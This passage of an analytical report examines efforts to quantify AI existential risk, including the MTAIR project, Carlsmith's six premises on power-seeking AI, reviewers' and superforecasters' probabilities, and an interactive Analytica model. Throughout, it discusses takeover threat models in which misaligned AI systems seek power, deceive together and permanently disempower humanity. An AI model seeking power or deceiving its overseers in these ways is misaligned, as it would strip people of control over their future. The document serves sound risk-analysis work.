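- **Second-order probabilities** describe the expert's uncertainty as a distribution over probabilities. A guesser's distribution might be spread widely around 50%.
- **Imprecise probabilities** use a range, such as 20% to 80%, without saying which values inside it are more likely.
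- **Dempster–Shafer theory** lets an expert leave some weight uncommitted. With 0.3 on "yes", 0.2 on "no" and 0.5 on neither, the probability of "yes" could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8.

Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and an expert puts the probability of each between 20% and 80%. Multiplying the low ends and the high ends gives a risk between 0.8% and 51%. In the earlier example, a year's delay for testing was worthwhile if the risk was above 10%, and this range includes risks both above and below that, so it can't be used to decide whether to delay. If the expert instead gives each step a distribution with a mean of 50%, and the three are independent, the mean risk is 12.5% and delay is narrowly worthwhile.

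The team hadn't settled on a method but leaned toward distributions because they were simpler and because it wanted the model to inform decisions. But a conclusion can then depend heavily on the shape of a distribution that the expert may have largely guessed.

An expert's uncertainty can also mean that the diagram needs another arrow. In one of the team's examples, an expert expects hardware to improve at different rates depending on whether AI speeds up economic growth before HLMI arrives. A single distribution for hardware would hide this dependence, so the interviewer should add growth as a parent of the hardware node. In practice, the interviewer can't entirely separate building the diagram from eliciting the numbers.

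The choice of method is still open. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that risk analysts needn't limit themselves to probabilities and recommends additional tools. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that work on catastrophic AI risk usually conveys uncertainty through narrative or multiple scenarios, even though the scenarios' structure and the values of key parameters are disputed.

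### Doubts about the whole model

The team also planned to include "meta-uncertainties", factors that should affect a decision based on the model but don't correspond to any specific question about AI:

- how reliable long-term forecasting is
- how reliable expert elicitation is, including the team's own
- whether the model has the right structure
- whether the team chose the right historical cases for comparison
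- which cognitive biases might be involved
- what nobody has thought of

Someone who distrusts long-term forecasts could use the first of these to give the model's conclusions less weight. Suppose two people accept every number in a model that puts the risk at 20%, and both would say 1% if they ignored the model. One gives the model a weight of 90% and arrives at 18%. The other gives it 30% and arrives at 6.7%, although they differ only in how far they trust the model.

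Something similar may have happened in a forecasting tournament that brought together superforecasters and people from the AI safety community. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the two groups agreed on many quantitative predictions about future AI but still disagreed about the risk after discussing it. The article suggests that the superforecasters had a more general scepticism toward arguments for AI risk, which a map without meta-uncertainties could not represent.

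### What became of the plan

The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report quotes the team's application. Manheim received $80,000 after the Applied Physics Laboratory declined to fund a second year. The project's goals for 2020–2021 were to refine the model and describe it in a series of posts, to "perform a series of elicitations" with AI safety experts, and to publicise the results with an interactive probabilistic model.

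The fund manager who wrote up the grant trusted Manheim's judgment and found the group promising, but called the project "quite high-level and vague". The manager's best guess was that the grant would give some promising researchers more time to think about AI risk.

| Goal | What the team produced |
|---|---|
| Describe the model | The 2021 posts and the 2022 report |
| Elicit experts' views | A pile-sorting method tested internally, with no published results from outside experts |
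| Release an interactive probabilistic model | A 2023 online model based on Carlsmith's argument, separate from the large map |
| Show which uncertainties matter most | A plan for the analysis, with no published ranking |

The team built the 2023 model as part of the MTAIR project, but took its expert estimates from reviewers whom the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had asked to assess Carlsmith's report. The model doesn't quantify most of the 2021 map, such as the seven paths to HLMI or the arguments from human evolution.

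### Meyer's account of the project

Later descriptions credit the project with more. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) used MTAIR as the starting point for software that extracts models from text. Meyer wrote in the foundations chapter that seemingly fundamental disagreements "sometimes evaporated" once people had to specify the disputed probabilities.

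Meyer gave no example, and the project's own documents make the claim hard to believe. In 2021 the team said the quantitative stage was still largely being planned. Readers' comments did make some disputes more specific, as in the exchange about earlier intelligent species, but that exchange was about evidence. The Open Philanthropy reviewers did provide numbers, which varied dramatically. A few were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem at all.

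Meyer also credited MTAIR with a sensitivity analysis that "revealed which empirical questions actually mattered". The evidence for this is just as weak. The chapter reproduces an MTAIR diagram that lists sensitivity analysis among the model's uses, but the team had introduced the 2021 version of that diagram as "notional", an illustration of what a finished model might do. Meyer may have mistaken a planned analysis for a completed one. The 2023 article lets users change the inputs and see the effects, but it doesn't rank the questions by importance.

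The third claim is that each model took 200 to 400 expert-hours. Meyer attributed the range to "team reports and model complexity" without citing a report, and said the hours included probability elicitation, which the team hadn't done for the large map. An undated *Research Proposal* for Meyer's software project mentions "intensive manual labor" but gives no hours.

It is also unclear what "each model" refers to. The thesis describes separate models for separate worldviews, whereas the proposal says that MTAIR mainly produced a synthesis of views. The proposal's description is closer to the 2021 map, which put many people's arguments into one diagram. If that whole map had taken 400 hours, the nine people named in the grant application would have spent an average of 44 hours each, little more than a working week, which is far too little for a project that ran for more than a year and covered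 everything from brain emulation to economic growth. A few hundred hours might be about right for one module or for the 2023 model, but the figure is Meyer's estimate and shouldn't be treated as a measurement of how long such maps take to build by hand.

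## Carlsmith's six premises and his reviewers' numbers

The MTAIR team never collected probabilities for its large map. Carlsmith (2021) made a much shorter argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, dividing the case for worrying about AI into six premises and giving a probability for each. His employer, Open Philanthropy, asked outside reviewers to do the same and later commissioned a group of superforecasters. At least 33 people besides Carlsmith gave probabilities, though some did not give one for every premise.

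The premises concern APS systems. An APS system must outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. It must also make plans using a model of the world that is reasonably accurate about what gaining power over people would achieve.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
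| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems do seek power this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
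| 6. Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation, because machine learning selects for good behaviour without directly controlling the goals behind it. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, which he thought might be much easier to achieve, partly because ordinary testing should reveal many problems. He therefore put the third premise at only 40%. He also gave the fifth premise 40%, because $1 trillion in damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less severe than humanity permanently losing control.

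In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10%. His note gives no new numbers for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he changed. He also warned that his estimate was unstable. Using low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### Six numbers instead of 63

The premises form a chain, which is about the simplest Bayesian network in which any node depends on another:

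```
Timelines --> Incentives --> Alignment difficulty
                                      |
                                      v
Catastrophe <-- Disempowerment <-- High-impact failures
```

If each of six yes/no nodes depended on all the earlier ones, the probability tables would need 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 numbers. Carlsmith needs only six because his argument requires every premise to hold, so he estimates each premise's probability only for the case where all the earlier ones are true. If each node stands for "this premise and all the earlier ones hold", every node after the first has a single parent, and its probability is zero when that parent is false.

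This simplification leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as someone accidentally deploying a dangerous system that nobody found attractive. Carlsmith therefore described the product as a lower bound and said he would probably add a percentage point or two. The simplification also means that the log-ratio method from the Ann and Bob example gives the same answer in any order, so it can be used on real people's numbers.

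### The reviews

Twelve reviews are public. Some reviewers filled in a questionnaire, including Aschenbrenner (2021) and Garfinkel, whose documents are both titled *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Others wrote more freely, as Soares, of MIRI, did in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* The other public reviews came from four philosophers (Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace), the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Neel Nanda, the forecaster Eli Lifland, a software engineer on an AI research team (Anonymous 1) and an academic computer scientist (Anonymous 2). An economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in this format.

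The table gives each person's six probabilities, in percent, from the highest risk to the lowest.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Own overall figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 69% | above 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11% | 12% |
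| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none | 1.7% (five premises) | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
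| Anonymous 2 | >99 | 50 | none | >80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | none | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

The highest overall figure is more than three million times the lowest. The reviewers worked at different times, so some of the spread may come from advances in AI between reviews. Aschenbrenner wrote his review in August 2021, while Lifland's was added to the public list in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023.

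### Which premises carry the gap

Kokotajlo gave the highest complete set of answers in the original exercise. Comparing him with three people at the low end gives these shares of the gap:

| Premise | Kokotajlo and Garfinkel | Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo and Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Incentives | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| Alignment difficulty | 34% | 14% | 46% |
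| High-impact failures | 13% | 7% | 8% |
| Disempowerment | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| Catastrophe | 6% | 15% | 0% |
| Ratio of their products | 108 | 84 | about 2 million |

Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner estimate almost the same risk, but they disagree with Kokotajlo mainly about different premises. The largest share of Garfinkel's gap with Kokotajlo comes from whether alignment is hard, while the largest share of Aschenbrenner's comes from whether people could stop a misaligned AI once it had started doing serious damage (disempowerment). A debate planned for one of them would therefore suit the other poorly. Still, alignment difficulty and disempowerment together account for about half the gap or more in all three cases, so they are the best premises to start with when someone's numbers are unknown.

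The incentives premise explains very little of the disagreement, which is surprising because it is the closest premise to "Agentive AGI?", Cottier and Shah's strong crux. Carlsmith gave it 80%, and most of the remaining 20% came from the possibility that collections of specialised systems, like Drexler's services, would do the work instead of agents. Garfinkel thought the distinction between agents and such collections might be extremely important, but he also gave the premise 80%. He expected modularity to matter for how misalignment would arise and how easily people could prevent it, which would affect his numbers for later premises.

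Wallace and Anonymous 1 both put the risk at 2%, even though they differ on all five of the premises they both answered, because the differences nearly cancel. Wallace gave APS systems only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070, but thought misaligned ones would almost certainly do great damage. Anonymous 1 gave APS systems a 90% chance of being feasible by then, and misaligned ones a 10% chance of doing great damage.

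The reviewer Aschenbrenner's account of his own view partly matches the arithmetic. He wrote that his two main disagreements with the report were about correction (the fifth premise) and catastrophe (the sixth). In the log-ratio comparison with Carlsmith, those premises account for 30% and 28% of the gap, and timelines account for the other 42%. He therefore named the right two among the premises the report argues for, but timelines, which it barely discusses, account for the largest share. Carlsmith had left timelines to other work and told readers to substitute their own number.

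Progress since 2021 makes a low probability for the timelines premise hard to defend. If everyone now gave it 95% and changed nothing else, Wallace's product would rise from 1.7% to 16%. Garfinkel's would rise only to 1.3%, still about 40 times lower than Kokotajlo's, because he and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about what happens after APS systems become feasible.

### The argument behind the fifth premise

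Aschenbrenner gave disempowerment a low probability because he expected competing agents to restrain a misaligned AI. He pointed out that powerful agents such as Amazon and the Chinese state already have aims that conflict with most people's, and that others keep them in check. A misaligned AI would face many other AIs, and he found it implausible that all of them would fail in the same way. He thought the catastrophe scenarios required either a very sudden takeoff or a long deception by many systems at once.

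Carlsmith replied in the same document that chimpanzees have lost control of their future even though no single human rules the world. Similarly, AIs could hold one another in check while people fell behind all of them. He also saw an obvious reason for AIs to fail together, since if nobody has worked out how to align such systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. Both men put the probability that alignment is difficult at 40%, so the chain of premises correctly places their disagreement in what would follow from that difficulty.

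Soares thought the same number was too low. He argued that few AIs would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so the world would rarely get a warning. If a warning did come, he expected the world to waste the chance, as he thought it had with the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling but thought a rogue AI that killed 50 million people would produce an extreme worldwide backlash. He said he was considering raising his number for the fifth premise, though, because damage on that scale and full disempowerment might go together more often than he had assumed.

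### What the superforecasters said

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, for the superforecasters' review. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, answered Carlsmith's six questions separately. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in, and gave final answers in May 2023.

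| Premise | Carlsmith | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 | Share of the gap, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | −6% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | −4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% | −12% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | 27% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% | |
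| Own overall figure | 5% | 0.3% | 1% | |

The negative shares mean that the superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. They thought APS systems were more likely, and alignment more likely to be hard, but they expected people to cope. Disempowerment accounts for the largest share of the gap in both rounds, at 65% in May 2023 and 62% with the September medians. In the comparison between Kokotajlo and Garfinkel, alignment difficulty had the largest share.

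The median answers to the premises don't belong to any one person, so their product can differ from the group's overall estimate. Multiplying the May medians gives a risk 25 times lower than Carlsmith's, while the group's overall estimate is only five times lower. Between the two rounds, the product of the medians fell by a factor of about four, yet the median overall estimate more than tripled. Some individuals' answers show the same mismatch. One of the AI experts gave six probabilities that multiply to 0.007% and an overall risk of 5%, so the premises explain almost nothing about that expert's forecast.

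Part of the gap may also come from the definition of an APS system. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 but only a 40% chance that AGI would exist by then. Carlsmith accepted that the two answers are compatible because the thresholds differ, but he questioned whether they differ enough to justify such different probabilities. If the superforecasters had a weaker system in mind, they would give a higher probability for timelines and lower probabilities for damage and disempowerment. One of them gave two sets of answers, for two readings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them for the public table.

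Individual answers on the sixth premise ranged from 0.1% to 100% in September 2022. Carlsmith considered it largely an ethical question, on which he saw less reason to defer to forecasters. Someone who thinks a world run by AIs might be good can agree with him about every event in the chain and still give a much lower risk.

### Reviewers who did not fit the premises

Everyone on the public list answered at least one question, but three of the twelve reviewers left something out. Soares at first answered a three-premise version of the argument, with 85%, 95% and 95%. He had his own idea of which AI systems were worth worrying about and used it "instead of trying to contort my thinking around Joe's". He chose his six numbers in the table later, "off the cuff".

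Those two sets of numbers can be used to test whether it matters how Carlsmith divided the argument. Carlsmith gave 65%, 35% and 20% for the three-premise version. On that version, 9% of the gap between him and Soares comes from timelines, 35% from alignment and 55% from what follows. Grouping the six-premise results in the same way gives 10%, 40% and 50%, so the two disagree in nearly the same places on both versions. But Soares's overall estimate fell from 77% to 69% when he used more steps, which supports his complaint that long chains push estimates down.

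Anonymous 2 gave no number for alignment difficulty. According to Carlsmith's summary, this reviewer was hesitant about the definition of APS systems and thought the framing neglected the link between AI misuse and misalignment. If a world that handles misuse badly would also handle misalignment badly, a chain of premises about misalignment alone omits a factor that affects several of them. Carlsmith also notes in his table that the reviewer's number for timelines could mean above 99% or above 0.99%, and that the reviewer may have misread the sixth premise.

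Wallace gave no number for the sixth premise, and one superforecaster gave none for the third. Garfinkel answered all six questions but wrote of the central hypothesis, "I don't feel like I have a great grip on it conceptually." He put disempowerment at 30% but wasn't sure whether a world run by emulated human brains would count as one where humanity had lost power, and could see a case for either answer.

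These gaps weaken any claim to have found where the experts disagree. The log-ratio method works only for people who accept the premises, and Soares and Anonymous 2, whose views fit them worst, are near opposite ends of the range of estimates. The reviewers who were left out or made to fit are the most likely to disagree about the argument's structure. The decomposition can show that Kokotajlo and Garfinkel differ most on alignment difficulty, but it can't show where the reviewers as a whole differ most.

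### High on one premise, high on the others

Reviewers who gave a high number for one premise tended to give high numbers for others. Rank correlation measures this tendency. It is 1 if the reviewers fall in the same order on two premises and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Across the eleven reviewers who gave numbers for the first five premises, the correlation is positive for eight of the ten pairs of premises. The strongest correlation, 0.86, is between alignment difficulty and disempowerment. The sample is small, but this correlation is still 0.76 without Soares and Thorstad, the reviewers at the two extremes.

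This pattern most likely arises because reviewers differ about something outside the diagram that affects several premises. The chain itself doesn't explain it, because each number is already conditional on the earlier premises. A reviewer who doubts that alignment is hard, for example, still has to assume that it is when answering the fifth question.

Takeoff speed could do this. Suppose two experts disagree only about the chance of a fast takeoff, which one puts at 0.8 and the other at 0.2. Both put the chance that alignment is difficult at 0.8 if takeoff is fast and 0.3 if it is slow. If alignment is difficult, both put the chance of disempowerment at 0.9 with a fast takeoff and 0.2 with a slow one. Asked for Carlsmith's premises on alignment difficulty and disempowerment, the first expert should answer 0.70 and 0.84, and the second 0.40 and 0.48. The disempowerment answers take into account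 that difficult alignment is evidence of a fast takeoff. The log-ratio method would then divide their disagreement equally between the two premises, much as it misplaced Ann's disagreement with Carol.

Soares argued that if the first few stages of a story come true, some underlying force is probably driving the rest. In reply, Carlsmith suggested three candidates: a fast or concentrated takeoff, a generally incompetent civilisation, and the possibility that "Eliezer [Yudkowsky] is right about stuff in general". The third is a belief about whom to trust, and it could raise all of a person's probability estimates at once.

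The date when APS systems arrive is another candidate. The first premise is only that they become feasible by 2070, so it is true whether that happens in 2030 or 2069. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, so when he assumed the first premise and considered alignment, he was presumably imagining researchers with less than a decade to prepare, whereas someone with longer timelines was imagining several decades. The correlation between timelines and alignment difficulty is 0.69, which fits this explanation. Carlsmith doubted that the difficulty of alignment itself depended much on timelines, but in his report he also calls 50 years a long time in which to make progress on it.

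The superforecasters' separate answers from September 2022 show much less of the pattern. Among the 20 who gave numbers for both alignment difficulty and disempowerment, the correlation is 0.24. Perhaps the common cause is a general outlook that people acquire by taking part in the debate about AI risk, which most of the superforecasters hadn't done. Or perhaps the superforecasters judged each question more independently. The published tables include no forecasts of takeoff speed, so they can't show which explanation is right.

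## The 2023 Analytica model of existential risk

In 2023, members of the MTAIR team and the makers of Analytica turned Carlsmith's premises and his reviewers' numbers into an interactive model. It has about 150 objects (variables, modules and other parts of its diagram), and anyone can run it in a web browser. The modellers introduced it in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* and invited readers to enter their own probabilities and compare them with the reviewers'.

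The front page has six sliders, one for each premise. A user can also select one or more reviewers and see what risk their answers imply. The chain of premises is the model's inside view. Its outside view comes from more general arguments, such as those based on how often predictions of catastrophe have come true.

```
Six sliders ---------+
                     +--> Inside view ---+
Reviewers' answers --+                   |

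+--> Final credence
Two general credences --> Outside view --+
```

Suppose a user sets the sliders to Carlsmith's numbers. The model multiplies them, showing the running product after each premise, and gets about 5%. The user finds Nanda's review equally convincing and gives it the same weight. Nanda's answers multiply to 9%, so the inside view comes to 7%.

The user then enters two credences, or degrees of belief, for the outside view. On this scale, 0 means that the general arguments imply no risk and 1 means that they imply certain catastrophe. Credences of 0.05 and 0.01 with equal weights average 3%. If the user wants the inside view to count three times as much as the outside view, the final credence is

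(3 × 7% + 1 × 3%) / 4 = 6%

This calculation uses ordinary weighted averages, which fit the modellers' description of the weights, although they don't spell out the formula.

### Five reference classes

The modellers discuss five groups of past cases or predictions that a user might compare with the argument for AI risk.

| Reference class | Argument | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New species | Intelligence let humans displace other animals, so a more intelligent AI could displace humans | Raises it |
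| Arguments for existential risk | Well-argued predictions of catastrophe have failed before | Lowers it |
| The most important century | Any given century is unlikely to be the most important, but today's rapid growth can't last long and may end in dramatic change | Could do either |
| Futurism | Long-range forecasters get little feedback and rely on abstract concepts | Lowers it |
| Transformative technology | People have often overestimated new technologies, including AI | Lowers it |

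Predictions of catastrophe fail partly because of what the modellers call "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how hard people will work to prevent a disaster once warned of it. They point out that the Cold War rivals avoided nuclear war despite their deep hostility.

Some of these arguments appear in the diagram only as notes, with dashed arrows that play no part in the calculation, so the user has to turn them into credences, which is difficult. If futurists are unreliable, that is a reason to give Carlsmith's chain less weight, but it doesn't imply any particular level of risk. A user who enters a low credence for this reason and also lowers the weight on the chain has counted the same doubt twice.

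Some of the evidence is also out of date. The modellers quote a superforecaster team that expected AI progress to plateau again this decade, but so far it has sped up.

### Fitting a curve to the reviewers

The reviewers disagreed so much that the modellers thought no single average of their answers would be credible. The modellers instead treated the answers for each premise as a sample from a wider range of expert opinion and fitted a curve to them.

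An ordinary bell curve would run below 0% and above 100%. The modellers therefore used a logit-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on the log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

For each premise, the model converts the reviewers' answers to log-odds, a scale on which 10% is −2.2, 50% is 0 and 90% is 2.2. It measures the variance of the converted answers, draws random values from a bell curve with that variance, centred on the reviewers' median, and converts those values back into probabilities.

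A single reviewer can greatly affect the result. Ten reviews were public before Lifland's and Levinstein's, and nine of them give a number for alignment difficulty, ranging from 0.1% to 90% with a median of 50%. The log-odds of those nine answers have a standard deviation of 2.7, so about two-thirds of the fitted curve lies between 6% and 94%. About a sixth lies above 94%, higher than any of the nine answers, because the curve is symmetrical on the log-odds scale and stretching it down to cover Thorstad's 0.1% also stretches it up. Without his answer, the median is 60%, the standard deviation is 1.3, and two-thirds of the curve lies between 29% and 85%.

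### From 9% to below 1%

The modellers report a median risk of 9.15% among the reviewers. But when they fit curves to the reviewers' answers and multiply random draws from those curves, the median in one of their plots is below 1%.

The 9.15% is probably not the median of the reviewers' overall risk estimates, which is about 2% for the first ten reviewers and about 3% for all twelve. Multiplying the median answers to the six premises gives 8.2% for the first ten, or 9.3% without Anonymous 2. The model's "Median of all reviewers" option seems to work this way. The product of the medians is higher than the median overall estimate because many reviewers gave at least one premise a low probability, which is enough to make their overall estimate small.

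The further fall depends on how the model combines the curves. If the premises were perfectly correlated, so that anyone with the median answer to one had the median answer to all of them, the median risk would stay at 9.15% however wide the curves were. The model instead assumes that the premises vary independently, which in effect creates synthetic reviewers by combining answers drawn at random from the real ones. The wider the curves, the more of these synthetic reviewers have at least one very low probability.

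| How the answers combine | Median risk |
|---|---|
| Premises in lockstep | 9.15% |
| The reviewers' real answer sheets | 2% to 3% |
| Independent draws from the fitted curves | Below 1% |

The real reviewers fall in between, as expected from the positive correlations among their answers. The assumption of independence therefore causes the drop from the product of the medians, while the choice of reviewers affects its size, because outliers such as Thorstad widen the curves. The two effects can't be separated exactly because the modellers don't list the reviewers behind that plot. Two of their plots also differ slightly, with a tenth of experts above 17% in one and above 15% in the other.

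Separating each expert's answers from one another also makes the model less useful for explaining disagreement. The curves show that answers about timelines are spread almost evenly and that most answers to the sixth premise are close to 100%, but they no longer show the correlation between answers about alignment difficulty and answers about disempowerment.

### Why more doubt seems to lower the risk

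The model can also start from one person's estimates and gradually add uncertainty. Carlsmith's estimates give a 5% risk when treated as certain. As the probability distributions around them widen, the median risk falls to about 0.75%, which makes it look as if being less sure about AI lowers the risk.

Two premises are enough to see why this happens. Suppose each has a probability of 50%, which gives a risk of 25%. Now suppose we are unsure about both, and 10%, 50% and 90% seem equally plausible for each. There are nine equally likely combinations:

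| | Second premise 10% | Second premise 50% | Second premise 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First premise 10% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| First premise 50% | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| First premise 90% | 9% | 45% | 81% |

The middle value of the nine is 9%, so doubt has lowered the median from 25% to 9%. But the mean is still 25%, because the few high values make up for the many low ones. The modellers explain this with the formula

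E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

Here E is the mean, and the covariance, cov(x, y), is positive when x and y tend to be high or low together. If they vary independently, the covariance is zero and the mean of the product equals the product of the means.

The mean is also the right number to use for most decisions. If a coin flip decided whether the risk of catastrophe was 3% or 33%, the overall risk would be 18%, and someone choosing how much to spend on prevention should use that figure.

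The mean risk falls very slightly in the modellers' own plot because they widen each premise's curve while holding its median fixed. A premise at 95% has more room to move down than up, so its mean drops. With unlimited doubt, the mean of every premise would approach 50%, and the mean risk would approach 1 in 64, or 1.6%. Holding the means fixed instead removes this effect.

The modellers accept that the covariances are probably not zero. If the two premises in the table always had the same probability, whether 10%, 50% or 90%, the possible risks would be 1%, 25% and 81%. The median would stay at 25%, but the mean would rise to 36%. Being unsure about both premises for the same reason can therefore raise the mean risk.

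The effect is large in the reviewers' answers. Ten of them gave probabilities for all six premises. Multiplying each reviewer's six probabilities and then averaging the results gives 17%. Averaging the answers to each premise first and then multiplying, which treats the premises as independent, gives 7.6%. Someone who trusted the ten reviewers equally should use the 17% figure.

### Froolow's "Dissolving AI Risk"

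In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argued that uncertainty should lower estimates of AI risk. Bates posted the essay under the pseudonym Froolow as an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that wanted to test its views on AI. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using questions based on Carlsmith's premises. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then simulated 5,000 synthetic respondents, taking the answer to each question from a random person surveyed. About half of the simulated respondents' answers implied a risk below 3%, and Bates's best estimate was 1.6%.

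The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if there should be many. Multiplying best guesses can give a large expected number of civilisations even if there is a good chance that we are alone. For example, if a coin flip decided whether there were ten billion alien civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but finding none would not be surprising.

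*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* replies that this doesn't apply to AI. The chance that we are alone is the chance that the number of other civilisations is below one, so it depends on the low end of the distribution, whereas the chance of an AI catastrophe is the mean over everything we are unsure about.

Bates's own results support the reply. About 5% of the simulations had a risk of 50% or more. If we treat the simulations as equally likely possibilities, those cases alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points, so the overall risk can't be 1.6%. Bates got 1.6% by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very small risks a lot of influence. The ordinary mean was about 9.6%. When a commenter asked what would happen if each person's answers stayed together, Bates calculated a mean of 17.3%, so mixing answers from different people had lowered the mean by nearly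 half.

Bates cared more about the distribution than about any average. If we probably live in a low-risk world but might live in a very dangerous one, finding out which could be very valuable. In a reply to a commenter, Bates compared this to buying a house that has either a 1% or a 50% chance of catching fire each year, depending on which electrician did the wiring. The owner should find out which one it was before deciding what to do. That is good advice when the owner can find out, but a wide spread of opinion about AI doesn't show that we can find out which world we live in.

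### Does catastrophe need every step, or does survival?

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two kinds of risk model. Carlsmith's model is conjunctive because catastrophe requires all six conditions. Soares has a disjunctive view, in which any one of several conditions can cause catastrophe, so survival requires several things to go right.

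Soares gave an example in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to sound suitably uncertain might assign these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. Multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival, so the risk is 77.5%.

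Soares used those estimates, which weren't his own, to show that people who avoid confident answers tend to stay near 50% at each step, so the product of n steps tends toward 1 in 2ⁿ. Six steps at 50% give about 1.6%, whether they lead to catastrophe or to survival. He suspected that Carlsmith's estimate was low mostly because it treated catastrophe, rather than survival, as the outcome that required every step to happen.

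Reversing the frame also reverses the effect of doubt on the median. Suppose the two premises in the example are now things that must both go right for humanity to survive. The nine values in the table become chances of survival, and doubt lowers their median from 25% to 9%. The median risk therefore rises from 75% to 91%, while the mean risk stays at 75%.

The modellers don't clearly distinguish this reversal from a change of wording. If we replace "alignment is hard" at 40% with "alignment is not hard" at 60%, and do the same for the other premises, humanity survives if any one of the new statements is true. The logic is the same, so doubt still lowers the median risk. Reversing the effect requires a different claim about the world, that humanity survives only if several conditions all hold.

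Carlsmith replied to Soares that some arguments do depend on many separate things happening. His example was a prediction that you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thought the skill was to identify an argument's actual steps and make any factor that links them a separate premise. He also doubted that humanity needs all three of Soares's conditions, since a mediocre research community might still solve an easy version of the problem. If humanity had a 20% chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, its overall chance in the example would rise from 22.5% to 38%.

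The modellers connect the choice of frame to beliefs about how the world will respond. Soares expects many groups to work on AGI, any of which could cause a catastrophe until someone prevents it for good. Others think humanity could muddle through without a plan that guarantees safety, as it has with earlier threats. The sliders can't represent this structural disagreement. The modellers suggested building both versions and comparing them, but had built only Carlsmith's.

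Relations between the steps matter in other models too. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) discusses a model in which several layers of protection could each prevent disaster. Grossi argues that someone with no information about the layers should think doom more likely than it first appears, because of how the layers are related.

### A workshop on the premises

One of the modellers later discussed the model with fellows of PIBBSS, a research fellowship in AI safety, and posted a summary in the comments. The participants had trouble with the third premise, that alignment is difficult. They took it to mean that at least one APS system is misaligned, and that any given system has a reasonable chance of being so. But careful developers might still have aligned systems, which could help defend against misaligned ones.

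This makes it hard to assign probabilities to the later premises. Suppose alignment is difficult, and there is an even chance that aligned systems exist to defend people. If disempowerment has a probability of 10% with those defenders and 70% without them, its overall probability is 40%. Someone who considers only one of these cases will answer 10% or 70%, so two people could give different answers while agreeing on all the underlying probabilities. Some participants suggested splitting the premise into one about whether people build misaligned systems and another about how hard aligned ones are to build.

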